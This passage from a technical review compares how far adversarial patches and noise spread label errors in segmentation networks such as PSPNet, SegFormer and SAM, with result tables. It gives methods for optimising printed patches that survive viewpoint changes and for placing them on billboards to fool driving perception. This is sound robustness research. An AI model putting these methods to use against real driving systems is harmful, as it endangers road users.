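Subtracting the patch's area from each rate gives a minimum for the effect outside the patch. In PSANet, a patch covering 1% of the image changed 37% of the labels, so labels changed across at least 36% of the image where the attack had not altered the pixels. For the largest patch, the minimum is 74% in PSPNet, 33% in DANet and 9% in FCN. In Nakka and Salzmann's examples, the damage to FCN's label map stays around the patch, while in PSPNet and PSANet it extends far beyond it.

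PSPNet's rate jumps from 27% to 83% when the patch grows from 4% to 9% of the image. A global average could cause this jump because it shifts the logits everywhere together, so a slightly larger shift may exceed most margins at once.

The gap between the architectures is smaller on Pascal VOC. The smallest patch changed 6% of the labels in FCN, the network without context, and 4% in PSANet. The largest patch changed 20% in FCN and 56% in PSANet. One possible reason for the smaller gap is that Cityscapes images share a similar layout, with the road below and buildings at the sides. A fixed patch can exploit this regularity, especially in PSANet, whose attention weights depend on relative position. VOC photographs vary much more, and 100 of them may be too few to train a universal patch.

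### Encoder-decoders

In the supplement to their preprint, Nakka and Salzmann also test a U-Net, which they trained themselves because they had no ready-made version. The l-infinity attack had success rates of 70% at 50 pixels, 60% at 100 and 47% at 150 against the U-Net, nearly the same as against PSANet. The smallest universal patch changed 26% of the U-Net's labels.

This is surprising for a network without global pooling or attention. In the original U-Net, a signal can travel only about 100 pixels sideways, so noise 150 pixels away could not have changed any labels. The version in the test must have had a deeper encoder or some other way to carry signals across the image. Its mIoU was also only 33.7% on clean images, so its margins were probably narrow. The result shows that an encoder-decoder can be vulnerable to distant noise, but it doesn't establish how vulnerable a well-trained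 one would be.

More evidence on encoder-decoders comes from optical flow, a different task in which a network estimates how far each pixel moves between two video frames. In *Attacking Optical Flow*, Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) pasted a circular patch into both frames. They optimised the patch to reverse the estimated direction of motion. During training, they placed it at random positions and slightly varied its size and angle so that it would work anywhere in the image.

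They compared encoder-decoders with spatial pyramid networks, which first estimate the motion on a small version of the frames and then refine it at higher resolutions. Despite the name, this has little in common with PSPNet's pyramid pooling. The table shows the average endpoint error on driving scenes, meaning the distance in pixels between the estimated and the true motion:

| Network | Type | No patch | Patch covers 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
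|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | Encoder-decoder | 14.56 | 29.07 | 40.27 | 82.41 | 95.32 |
| FlowNet2 | Encoder-decoder | 11.90 | 17.04 | 24.42 | 38.57 | 59.58 |
| SpyNet | Spatial pyramid | 20.26 | 20.59 | 21.00 | 21.22 | 21.00 |
| PWC-Net | Spatial pyramid | 11.03 | 11.37 | 11.50 | 11.86 | 12.52 |

A patch covering 0.1% of the image doubled FlowNetC's error. In one example, a patch covering 0.53% affected the estimated motion in about half of the image. In PWC-Net, the errors stayed within the patch. Ranjan and colleagues concluded that encoder-decoders are very sensitive to local attacks and that a spatial pyramid protects against them.

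*Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) disputes this explanation, citing FlowNetS. FlowNetS is an encoder-decoder without a spatial pyramid, and it closely resembles FlowNetC but lacks the correlation layer, which compares features from the two frames. It was quite robust to the same attack, so the encoder-decoder design cannot be the root cause, although the decoder may amplify the effect. FlowNet2's vulnerability doesn't support the original explanation, because FlowNet2 is a stack of several FlowNets and may inherit the weakness from one of them.

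The reply also limits how far the flow results apply to segmentation, because a segmentation network processes a single image and has no correlation layer between frames. In FlowNetC, a tiny patch can affect the output across the whole map, but that is no reason to expect the same of U-Net.

### Whole-image attacks give a different ranking

In Arnab and colleagues' tests, whether the networks with the most context do worst when noise covers the whole image depends on the dataset, the budget and the measure. If context made networks fragile in general, those networks should do worst consistently.

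On Cityscapes, PSPNet was usually the most robust network, even though it was among the most vulnerable to the indirect attacks. An untargeted iterative attack that changed pixels by up to 8 brightness levels left PSPNet with an IoU of 8.9% and FCN with 5.8%. But this PSPNet was built on a ResNet and the FCN on VGG, and the choice of backbone strongly affects robustness. On Pascal VOC, replacing VGG with a ResNet-101 raised FCN's IoU under the same attack from 10.0% to 14.2%, and DeepLab v2's from 7.6% to 13.1%.

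A fairer comparison comes from three networks that Arnab and colleagues trained on Pascal VOC, all with a ResNet-101. The table shows their IoU under the untargeted iterative attack:

| Network | Clean | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 68.8% | 42.0% | 31.0% | 23.3% | 14.2% |
| DeepLab v2 with ASPP | 73.3% | 47.3% | 32.2% | 22.1% | 13.1% |
| PSPNet | 75.9% | 51.1% | 30.8% | 16.5% | 7.8% |

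PSPNet performs best of the three networks at a budget of 1 and FCN performs worst, but the order reverses at budgets of 4 and 8. A targeted attack produced the same reversal. The number of attack steps grew with the budget, from two at a budget of 1 to ten at a budget of 8, so the more accurate networks may lead at the smallest budget partly because the attack there was weak. The results under the stronger attacks suggest that context reduces robustness somewhat even when the noise covers the whole image.

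In the most direct test of a context module, Arnab and colleagues attacked Yu and Koltun's network with and without its seven dilated layers. On Cityscapes, the module raised the clean IoU from 59.0% to 62.3%. With a budget of 1, the iterative attack reduced the IoU to 30.6% without the module and 31.4% with it. With a budget of 8, it reduced the IoU to 5.4% without the module and 5.1% with it. Arnab and colleagues measure robustness as the IoU under attack divided by the clean IoU, so they say the module slightly reduces it. In absolute terms, the two versions are almost equal under attack, despite the module's advantage on clean images.

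A conditional random field (CRF) is another way of using context. This processing step compares every pair of pixels and encourages pairs that are close together or similar in colour to take the same label. In tests, adding a CRF made an FCN much more robust to untargeted attacks. Stronger smoothing did not increase robustness, so the CRF's smoothing effect probably doesn't explain the improvement.

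The better explanation is that the CRF raised average confidence from 95.2% to 99.1%, which left the attack with only a small gradient to follow. Noise computed on the FCN alone was more effective against the FCN with the CRF than noise computed on that combined network, and targeted attacks hurt the versions with and without a CRF about equally. The CRF had therefore mostly made effective noise harder to find. This is a reason to distrust any ranking of architectures based on a single type of attack.

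### Is it accuracy or context?

Nakka and Salzmann conclude that "more accurate semantic segmentation networks are more sensitive to indirect local attacks", but the five networks give this only limited support. Their rankings by clean mIoU and by success rate at 100 pixels under the l-infinity attack have a correlation of 0.8, but random rankings of five networks would agree at least this well about one time in fifteen. Adding the U-Net, which is by far the least accurate of the six but as vulnerable as PSPNet at that distance, lowers the correlation to about 0.4.

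Comparisons between individual networks suggest that vulnerability depends on context rather than accuracy. DANet and FCN differ by only 0.01 in clean mIoU, yet noise 100 pixels away relabelled 43% of the object pixels in DANet and none in FCN. DRN was less accurate than FCN (0.64 compared with 0.66) but more vulnerable in nearly every test on Cityscapes. PSPNet and PSANet were about equally accurate, but the attack success rate at 150 pixels was twice as high for PSANet, and the smallest universal patch changed twelve times as many of its labels.

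Nakka and Salzmann measured clean mIoU at full resolution but attacked the networks at half resolution. In Arnab and colleagues' tests, halving the resolution lowered accuracy by 4.3 points for an FCN, 5.3 for a PSPNet and 10.7 for an ICNet. The differences in clean mIoU between FCN, DRN and DANet are small, so their ranking could have been different at half resolution.

The five public models differ in more than their context modules. DRN has a shallower ResNet than FCN, DANet has a deeper one, and separate teams trained them. FCN, PSPNet and PSANet are better matched because all three use a ResNet-50 and come from the team that created PSANet. The success rate at 100 pixels rises from 0% for FCN, which has no context module, to 60% for PSPNet, which uses pyramid pooling, and 65% for PSANet, which uses attention in two directions. This is the best evidence that the modules themselves spread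 the attack. However, accuracy also rises with context in these three networks, so only the comparisons with DANet, DRN and U-Net can separate the effect of context from that of accuracy.

General fragility probably doesn't explain such a large gap. When whole images were attacked, PSPNet's IoU ranged from about half of FCN's to slightly above it, depending on the attack budget, with both networks using ResNet-101. The two studies used different datasets and measures, but a difference of that size could hardly raise the success rate from 0% to 60%.

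## Do transformers spread local changes further than convolutional networks?

The networks in the previous section add pooling or attention to a convolutional encoder, while SegFormer, a transformer, uses attention throughout its encoder. In tests on street scenes, optimised changes did more damage outside the altered area in SegFormer than in most convolutional networks, but ordinary noise and snow did less.

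### Noise and snow on half the image

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues tested 14 public models on the 500 Cityscapes validation images. Two were SegFormers, in the sizes B0 and B1, and the other twelve were based on convolutions. The test had three steps:

1. Divide the image into squares of 256 × 256 pixels.
2. Corrupt each square with a probability of 0.5, for example with artificial snow or Gaussian noise, at a severity between 1 and 5.
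3. Measure accuracy separately in the corrupted and the clean squares.

If M marks the corrupted pixels, the two measures are

$$A_M=\frac{\sum_i M_i\,c_i}{\sum_i M_i},\qquad A_{\overline{M}}=\frac{\sum_i (1-M_i)\,c_i}{\sum_i (1-M_i)}$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the label of pixel i is correct and 0 otherwise. A high $A_M$ means that the network copes with the corruption itself, possibly with help from the clean surroundings. If $A_{\overline{M}}$ falls below the accuracy on clean images, the damage has spread to pixels that nobody changed. These are the results at severity 5, averaged over five runs:

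| Accuracy (%) | Clean image | Noise, corrupted half | Noise, clean half | Snow, corrupted half | Snow, clean half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B0 | 79.3 | 34.8 | 73.0 | 19.6 | 69.9 |
| SegFormer-B1 | 80.9 | 42.2 | 77.7 | 21.1 | 74.5 |
| BiSeNet, Xception-39 | 70.6 | 12.1 | 43.4 | 20.6 | 51.3 |
| BiSeNet, ResNet-18 | 78.0 | 21.5 | 62.4 | 19.7 | 62.0 |
| BiSeNet, ResNet-101 | 82.3 | 22.4 | 70.7 | 19.8 | 68.2 |
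| DDRNet-23 | 83.2 | 13.7 | 59.8 | 18.5 | 65.1 |
| DDRNet-23 Slim | 80.8 | 15.0 | 58.3 | 20.1 | 60.4 |
| ICNet | 72.7 | 20.8 | 47.8 | 20.4 | 47.6 |
| PSPNet | 81.6 | 15.6 | 59.8 | 11.6 | 60.4 |
| DeepLabv3, MobileNet | 76.7 | 20.2 | 57.6 | 25.2 | 59.9 |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet | 80.6 | 16.3 | 58.1 | 22.3 | 66.1 |
| PIDNet-S | 80.0 | 12.2 | 52.8 | 18.2 | 61.2 |
| PIDNet-M | 80.6 | 10.1 | 64.4 | 22.6 | 67.1 |
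| PIDNet-L | 82.1 | 15.6 | 63.3 | 19.0 | 67.4 |

With noise in half of the image, SegFormer-B1 lost only about 3 points in the other half, while PSPNet lost about 22 and PIDNet-S about 27. So even a change that isn't optimised can spread, and in this test it spread more in the convolutional networks.

Inside the corrupted squares, SegFormer was clearly better under noise but not under snow, where DeepLabv3 with a MobileNet encoder had the highest accuracy. When only a small share of squares was corrupted, DeepLabv3 handled snow about as well as SegFormer, but its errors rose faster as that share grew.

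The encoder matters at least as much as the choice between convolution and attention. With three different encoders, BiSeNet's accuracy in the clean half of the image ranged from 43.4% to 70.7% when the other half contained noise. The best of the three was only 2.3 percentage points behind SegFormer-B0.

The test also provides little evidence about how far the effects spread. A random pixel in a square of this size is on average only 43 pixels from the nearest edge, and the adjacent square is corrupted half the time. Many errors in the clean half could therefore come from short-range effects.

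The accuracy figures probably give every class equal weight, although the formula counts pixels. The clean results are labeled "MAcc", a common abbreviation for accuracy averaged over classes, and 70% to 83% would be very low for the share of all Cityscapes pixels classified correctly. If the figures are class averages, accuracy on a small class such as poles or riders affects them as much as accuracy on the road.

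### One small square, attacked several times

For the adversarial test, Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues placed a square of noise, 100 or 200 pixels wide, at the centre of the image, with an l-infinity limit of 16/255 or 32/255. They measured accuracy only outside the square, because almost any network fails inside it.

A single attack can miss vulnerable pixels. Separate attacks on the classes road, sky and car, all from the same square, each damaged a different part of the label map. An attack on all classes at once produced nearly the same result as the attack on road, perhaps because most pixels in the image were road. An untargeted attack adds up the losses of many pixels, and a perturbation that raises the loss for some pixels may not raise it for others.

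Their solution is to attack the same square repeatedly:

1. Run the network on the clean image and mark all correctly labelled pixels as the fooling mask F.
2. Compute a perturbation inside the square that raises the loss at the pixels in F. The main test used 50 gradient steps.
3. Find the pixels in F that now have a wrong label, and record those labels in a cumulative map.
4. Remove these pixels from F.
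5. Return to the clean image and compute a new perturbation for the remaining pixels. After a fixed number of attacks, measure accuracy on the cumulative map.

For example, suppose ten pixels outside the square have correct labels. The first perturbation changes the labels of pixels 1 to 6. The second is optimised for the other four pixels. It changes the labels of pixels 7, 8 and 9, but pixels 1 to 4 are correct again. The cumulative map contains nine errors, although the first image had six and the second had five.

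The cumulative result therefore counts the pixels that at least one of the perturbations can mislabel. This is useful for assessing each pixel's safety, but a camera records one image at a time, and a single perturbation may not cause all the errors on the map. The count also understates the worst case for each pixel, since errors rose further when the attack used 200 or 250 steps.

With a 200-pixel square and a perturbation limit of 16/255, one attack removed about 60% of SegFormer's original accuracy outside the square, and five attacks together removed about 95%. PSPNet's errors also rose strongly with repeated attacks. In one example, the third attack on PSPNet alone affected the entire image.

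Even the 100-pixel square had a strong effect on the transformers. After three attacks, accuracy outside the square fell from 0.73 to 0.25 with a limit of 16/255, and to 0.17 with a limit of 32/255. These figures are also cumulative. The starting accuracy of 0.73 is lower than the clean accuracy of either SegFormer in the table above, so the two tests evidently used different settings.

DeepLabv3 with a ResNet was much more robust, and PSPNet's accuracy dropped substantially with the 200-pixel square. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues show most of these results in bar charts without exact values, so the order of the networks is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

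They attribute DeepLabv3's robustness to the limited receptive field of convolutions. But DeepLabv3's theoretical receptive field covers the whole image, so a more likely reason is that its effective receptive field is small. They acknowledge that none of the convolutional networks they tested is purely convolutional.

Moving the square from the centre to the bottom left corner made little difference to the transformers, which suggests that its effect doesn't depend on being close to most of the image. The convolutional networks varied more, but for PSPNet and BiSeNet with a ResNet-101, the relative loss of accuracy differed by only about 0.06 and 0.05 between the two positions. A small difference could also mean that the attack barely affected the network at the centre, leaving little effect to lose in the corner.

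### Patches trained for many images

Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, trained one patch for each of seven networks. Each patch measured 200 × 200 pixels, about 1.9% of a full-size Cityscapes image, and always covered the centre. The patches were visible, with no norm budget limiting their colours. During training, the researchers randomly scaled, cropped and flipped the scenes, then pasted the patch on unchanged.

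As a baseline, they pasted a patch of random noise in the same place. This separates the effect of the optimised pattern from the loss caused by covering part of the scene. The results are for validation images that played no part in training the patches:

| Network | mIoU, random patch | mIoU, patch trained for this network | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | 0.812 | 0.449 | 0.363 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 0.684 | 0.299 | 0.385 |
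| PIDNet-M | 0.862 | 0.732 | 0.130 |
| PIDNet-L | 0.900 | 0.791 | 0.108 |
| PIDNet-S | 0.865 | 0.779 | 0.086 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 0.711 | 0.651 | 0.061 |
| ICNet | 0.656 | 0.620 | 0.035 |

SegFormer lost far more than five of the convolutional networks did, but BiSeNetV2 lost even more. BiSeNetV2's global average alone can't explain its loss, because BiSeNetV1 also has one and lost only 0.061. Each patch hardly affected any network except the one it was trained for. SegFormer's patch, for instance, left PIDNet-L at 0.900.

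Shekhar and colleagues conclude that damage stays local in convolutional networks but spreads across the image in SegFormer. Their evidence is a figure with four example images. In three of them, the damage to PIDNet-L, ICNet and BiSeNetV1 lies mostly around the patch, while in the fourth SegFormer labels distant sky and vegetation as building. BiSeNetV2 is not in the figure. Its mIoU fell by more than half, which would be surprising if the damage had stayed near the patch. Since mIoU does not show where errors occur, measuring errors at different distances from the patch would answer the question.

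The comparison between networks also isn't entirely fair, because their patches were trained differently. Patches for the convolutional networks were trained for 30 passes through the 2,975 training images in batches of six, or about 15,000 updates. SegFormer's patch was trained for 15 passes with one image at a time, or about 45,000 updates, which is three times as many, though each update was noisier.

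The PIDNet scores are also suspiciously high. PIDNet-L reached 0.90 on the validation images with a random patch, although its published score on the test images is 0.806. The public weights may come from a model that was also trained on the validation images. If so, PIDNet would have unusually wide margins on these images and seem more robust than it is.

A later patch gave a different ranking. In *OmniPatch*, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a single patch of the same size jointly on SegFormer and PIDNet-S. Compared with random noise, the patch lowered mIoU by 0.065 in SegFormer, 0.135 in PIDNet-S and 0.147 in PIDNet-L, which was not used in training. The drop in SegFormer was about the same as in BiSeNetV1 and smaller than in every other network tested.

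This doesn't show that SegFormer is robust. A patch that has to work on two networks is a compromise, and Aggarwal and colleagues had to reduce SegFormer's images to 75% of their size to save memory, which they warn prevents a comparison with the earlier patch. Together, the two studies show that SegFormer can have one of the largest losses or one of the smallest, depending on how the patch was made.

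Position also mattered for SegFormer in their tests. The loss relative to the clean image was 0.012 with the patch at the centre and 0.066 with the patch on or near poles, the class SegFormer was least certain about. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the corner test, because attention can make distance unimportant while labels with narrow margins are still easier to change.

### Resisting noise but not an attack

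Noise tests and attacks measure different things. Let D(δ) be the share of labels outside M that a change δ makes wrong. A noise test estimates the average of D over random changes, while an attack looks for the maximum within a budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,[D(\delta)]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D(\delta)$$

The average can be small even if the maximum is large. Suppose one pattern in a billion makes 90% of the labels wrong, and every other pattern makes 1% wrong. Random noise would almost always make 1% wrong, but an attacker who follows the gradient might find the rare pattern.

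Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, found the same contrast in image classifiers. They visualised the attention of DeiT, a transformer, and saw that it was lower on naturally corrupted patches on the main object but shifted towards adversarial patches. ResNets responded to corrupted patches much as they did to any others.

The softmax in attention can either suppress or amplify a local change. If noise covers half of a feature map, the noisy positions always get half the weight in a global average. Suppose instead that attention starts with equal weights and the noise lowers the scores of these positions by 3. Their combined weight then falls from 50% to 4.7%, and the output comes almost entirely from clean positions. An attacker raises the scores of a few positions until they dominate the output.

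This could explain SegFormer's results, but Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues did not measure its attention weights. They suggest that global attention lets SegFormer use the clean areas of a noisy image but also makes it vulnerable to attacks.

The noise tests and attacks also differed in the area they changed. Noise covered half of the image, while the 200-pixel square covered at most about 8%, if the images were halved as in Nakka and Salzmann's tests. A convolutional network may therefore lose more to ordinary noise than to an attack, because its average loss under a large change can exceed its maximum loss under a small one.

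### Combining both kinds of network

Because the two kinds of network have opposite strengths, Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues also tried averaging their outputs. They paired each of four convolutional networks with each SegFormer and computed

$$g_\gamma=\gamma f_1+(1-\gamma)f_2$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the class probabilities from the convolutional network and SegFormer. They then attacked the combined network itself, with five repeated attacks, so the attacker could take both parts into account.

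They report that with γ = 0.4, the combination kept most of the convolutional network's robustness to attacks and made far fewer errors under noise. The pairs with DeepLabv3 worked best. Accuracy on clean images did not fall, and for some values of γ it was higher than that of either network alone.

It is unclear which network had the larger weight at γ = 0.4. In the formula, γ is the convolutional network's weight. But according to the text, a higher γ makes the combination more robust to noise and less robust to attacks, as one would expect if γ were SegFormer's weight.

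The reported robustness is easier to understand if SegFormer had the smaller weight. Suppose an attack makes SegFormer assign a probability near 1 to "road" for a car pixel, while the convolutional network still assigns a probability near 1 to "car". The network with the larger weight then determines the label, so the pixel is still labelled car if the convolutional network has a weight of 0.6, but road if it has a weight of 0.4.

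### Is attention the cause?

No segmentation study discussed here changes only a transformer's attention while keeping the rest of the encoder and the training the same. The 14 public models differ in encoder, size and training as well as in their use of attention, and all the convolutional encoders are older or lighter designs.

Gu and colleagues came closer with image classifiers. They trained ResNets with the same procedure as DeiT models of similar size and accuracy. Each image had 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and they altered some of these either with natural corruptions at the highest severity or with an attack without a norm limit. The table shows the share of images, all correctly classified before, that each network then got wrong:

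| Errors (%) | 32 corrupted patches | 96 corrupted patches | 160 corrupted patches | 1 attacked patch | 2 attacked patches | 4 attacked patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.7 | 18.2 | 43.4 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 87.2 |
| DeiT-small | 1.8 | 7.4 | 22.1 | 61.5 | 95.4 | 100 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.8 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 39.4 | 73.8 | 96.1 |
| DeiT-tiny | 6.4 | 14.6 | 35.8 | 63.3 | 95.8 | 100 |

The same reversal occurred in street scenes, so differences in training probably don't explain all of it. Position had a similar effect. An attacked patch was about equally effective anywhere in the image against DeiT-tiny, but most effective near the centre against ResNet-18.

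An attacked patch covering 0.5% of the image contained 1.98% of the gradient for the correct class in DeiT-small and 0.42% in ResNet-50. Most of the gradient was still outside the patch, so the patch drew some attention but not all of it.

DeiT and ResNet still differ in more than attention. Smoothing DeiT's attention weights made it more robust to adversarial patches, which is more direct evidence that attention contributes to its vulnerability to them. But a classifier gives one label to the whole image, so none of these tests measures how far errors would spread across a label map.

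Architectural changes that don't involve attention can also affect robustness. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) converts a ResNet classifier step by step into ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that borrows ideas from transformers. In networks trained against attacks, a smoother activation function improved robustness to l-infinity noise but reduced it for l2 noise. Splitting the image into patches in the first layer improved robustness to l2 noise.

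Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, found no clear winner, and reported that recent convolutional networks, particularly ConvNeXt, can be as robust to changes in the data as the best transformers, and sometimes more so. A segmentation network with a ConvNeXt encoder might therefore close much of the gap to SegFormer under noise and snow, but none of the 14 models uses that encoder.

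*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a much larger benchmark of 76 segmentation models, also found that models with transformer encoders performed much better when natural corruption affected the whole image. However, it counts InternImage as a transformer, although InternImage uses a flexible form of convolution instead of attention. Part of the advantage may therefore come from newer and larger encoders.

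Almost all the models failed under whole-image attacks with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, so the benchmark can't rank the models on them. Large versions of SegFormer and InternImage kept some accuracy under l2 attacks, so SegFormer's weakness to a small square does not extend to every kind of attack.

Wide attention may even protect a transformer. *PatchGuard: Adversarially Robust Anomaly Detection and Localization through Vision Transformers and Pseudo Anomalies* (2025), which is unrelated to the earlier defence called PatchGuard, studies networks that find abnormal areas in images. On brain scans, attacks did less damage when attention was spread more widely. The paper argues that if each position attends only to itself, an attacker can alter that position's features with a smaller change.

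That argument concerns attacks that change the position itself. If a position attends only to itself, a change elsewhere can't reach it through attention. Wide attention can therefore make a position harder to attack directly but easier to attack through changes elsewhere.

Nakka and Salzmann's comparison of FCN, PSPNet and PSANet, which all use a ResNet-50, is still the closest thing to a controlled test in segmentation. It supports the view that attention spreads attacks. But PSANet has a single attention module after a convolutional encoder, so we can't use the comparison to tell how much of SegFormer's vulnerability comes from having attention in every stage.

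### Segment Anything and other promptable models

Newer segmentation models often take a prompt instead of a fixed list of classes. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which has a transformer encoder, takes an image and a prompt, such as a point or a box, and returns a mask of the indicated object. SAM2 extends this to video, and SAM3 also accepts a concept, such as "yellow bus", and finds every matching object.

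*On the Robustness of Segment Anything* (2023) reports a similar contrast for SAM, which handled most natural corruptions well, except for blur, but was vulnerable to projected gradient descent attacks. The paper does not compare SAM with a convolutional network trained on the same data, so it does not show whether attention is the reason for this contrast.

Later researchers looked for noise that works with any prompt, for example by attacking only the image encoder, which processes the image independently of the prompt. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) develops a universal attack on SAM2 because earlier attacks on SAM don't carry over directly to video. It describes some of those earlier attacks as localised because they make SAM miss specific objects. Such attacks restrict what this report calls the fooling mask F, but not necessarily the perturbation mask M, so they may still alter the whole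 image.

Two papers extend universal attacks to models that accept concepts as prompts. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) aims for a single perturbation that works across video frames and different prompts. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) attacks the step that determines whether a concept is present in the image.

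That step could matter for indirect attacks because one decision affects every mask for the concept. If a small change in one corner made SAM3 decide that the image contains no bus, it would lose every bus mask, however far from the change. The attack on SAM3 shows that this decision is vulnerable, but it was designed to work across concepts and images, not to measure how far the effect of a small change spreads.

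*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) used backdoor triggers in the image to distort SAM's masks, erase them, or create masks where there was no object, and all three attacks had high success rates. But the attacker had tampered with the training data, so the result shows what SAM can learn to do rather than how an untampered model responds to a local change. Measuring that response would require a distance test like Nakka and Salzmann's, with an untouched strip between the altered area and the object in the prompt.

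## Do printed patches in real scenes have the same reach?

In the tests so far, printed patches have not had the same reach as digital ones. When researchers drove towards a printed patch, the network mislabelled the area around the poster but not distant parts of the street. However, the poster was small, and the network had also resisted digital patches fairly well. The researchers did not print a patch for PSPNet, whose label maps collapsed in their digital tests.

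*Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues) tested patches on digital images, then in a driving simulator and finally on a street. *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) added pairs of patches and targeted attacks, and excluded the pixels under the patch when measuring accuracy on Cityscapes.

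### Making a patch that survives a change of view

Nesti and colleagues changed the attacker's loss to cause errors away from the patch. With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the correct class's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. A pixel that the patch has already caused the network to misclassify, with p = 0.01, contributes 0.99, while a pixel that is still classified correctly, with p = 0.95, contributes 0.05. The misclassified pixels therefore dominate the next update.

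To prevent this, they split the pixels outside the patch into two groups and gave each group's gradient a length of 1 before combining them:

$$g=\gamma\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{correct}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{correct}}\|_2}+(1-\gamma)\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{fooled}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{fooled}}\|_2}$$

Here γ is the share of these pixels that still have the correct label. If 70% are still correct, their gradient gets a weight of 0.7. In a test on ICNet with randomly placed patches, this loss converged after about 25 passes through the training images, while ordinary cross-entropy was still improving after 200.

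A patch in a street also has to work from many viewpoints. The usual method is expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises the average result over random changes:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,a,\eta}\big[L(f(\tilde{x}),y)\big]$$

where x is a training image, a is a random change in the patch's appearance, η is a random placement, and x̃ is the image with the patch in it. On Cityscapes, Nesti and colleagues added noise, scaled the patch to between 80% and 120% of its size, and moved it by up to half its width and height from the centre. They also penalised differences between neighbouring patch pixels, because printers and cameras blur fine patterns.

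Their scene-specific attack replaces the random placement with the true geometry of one billboard. If $p_S$ is a point on the billboard, its position in the image is

$$p_{\text{image}}=K\,T_{W\to C}\,T_{S\to W}\,p_S$$

where $T_{S\to W}$ converts billboard coordinates to street coordinates, $T_{W\to C}$ converts those to camera coordinates, and K projects the result onto the image. The attacker needs a geometric model of the scene, which the driving simulator CARLA provides.

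### Digital patches

Nesti and colleagues trained each patch on 250 Cityscapes images and tested it on the 500 validation images. These are the mIoU values for the largest patch, 300 × 600 pixels or 8.6% of the image. The last two columns come from Rossolini and colleagues:

| Network | No patch | Random noise | EOT patch | Patch trained at a fixed position | Random noise, outside patch | EOT patch, outside patch |
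|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.00 | not tested | not tested |
| BiSeNet | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| ICNet | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| DDRNet | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

Nesti and colleagues don't say whether they included the pixels under the patch in their scores. They probably did, since their scores with random noise are much lower than those measured outside the patch. For PSPNet this hardly matters, because errors under the patch alone could not lower the mIoU to 0.01.

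The networks ranked in the same order for the smallest patch, which covered 2.1% of the image. Compared with random noise, the EOT patch lowered mIoU by 0.34 in PSPNet, 0.18 in BiSeNet, 0.12 in ICNet and 0.08 in DDRNet.

This pattern of losses only partly matches the networks' context modules. PSPNet and BiSeNet, which lost most, both use global average pooling, but ICNet lost much less even though it probably inherits PSPNet's pooling. The networks also have different encoders. This BiSeNet used Xception-39, and in Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues' tests, BiSeNet was also least robust to noise with that encoder.

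Rossolini and colleagues also split the area of the largest patch between two smaller ones. This lowered mIoU outside the patches from 0.43 to 0.21 in ICNet and from 0.53 to 0.35 in DDRNet, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 in BiSeNet. Splitting a patch should gain little if it works through a global average, because its total area matters, but more if the damage stays nearby, because two patches can damage two areas. The results are therefore consistent with a wider reach in BiSeNet than in the other two networks.

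The images in Nesti and colleagues' supplementary material are consistent with this. The patch ruined PSPNet's entire label map, while the errors in ICNet and DDRNet stayed close to the patch. BiSeNet was in between.

Targeted attacks were much harder when one pair of patches had to work on every image. Pairs made for single images lowered DDRNet's IoU for pedestrians from 0.65 to 0.26, but a universal pair lowered it only from 0.89 to 0.88. The most effective universal attack relabelled road as sidewalk and reduced DDRNet's IoU for road from 0.98 to 0.12.

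### Billboards in a simulated street

In CARLA, the researchers put patches on billboards in three scenes and let the simulator render them. Each patch measured 3.75 × 7.5 metres. They first fine-tuned the networks on simulated images, and they left out PSPNet because it is too slow for real-time use. The mIoU values below include the pixels on the billboards:

| Network and scene | Random noise | Fixed-position patch | EOT patch | Scene-specific patch | Two random patches | Two scene-specific patches |
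|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet, 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| ICNet, 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| ICNet, 3 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| BiSeNet, 1 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| BiSeNet, 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| BiSeNet, 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| DDRNet, 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
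| DDRNet, 2 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| DDRNet, 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The patches trained at a fixed position were the strongest on Cityscapes, but here they did almost no more damage than random noise. Testing attacks that ignore changes of view is therefore a poor way to estimate what a real billboard could do.

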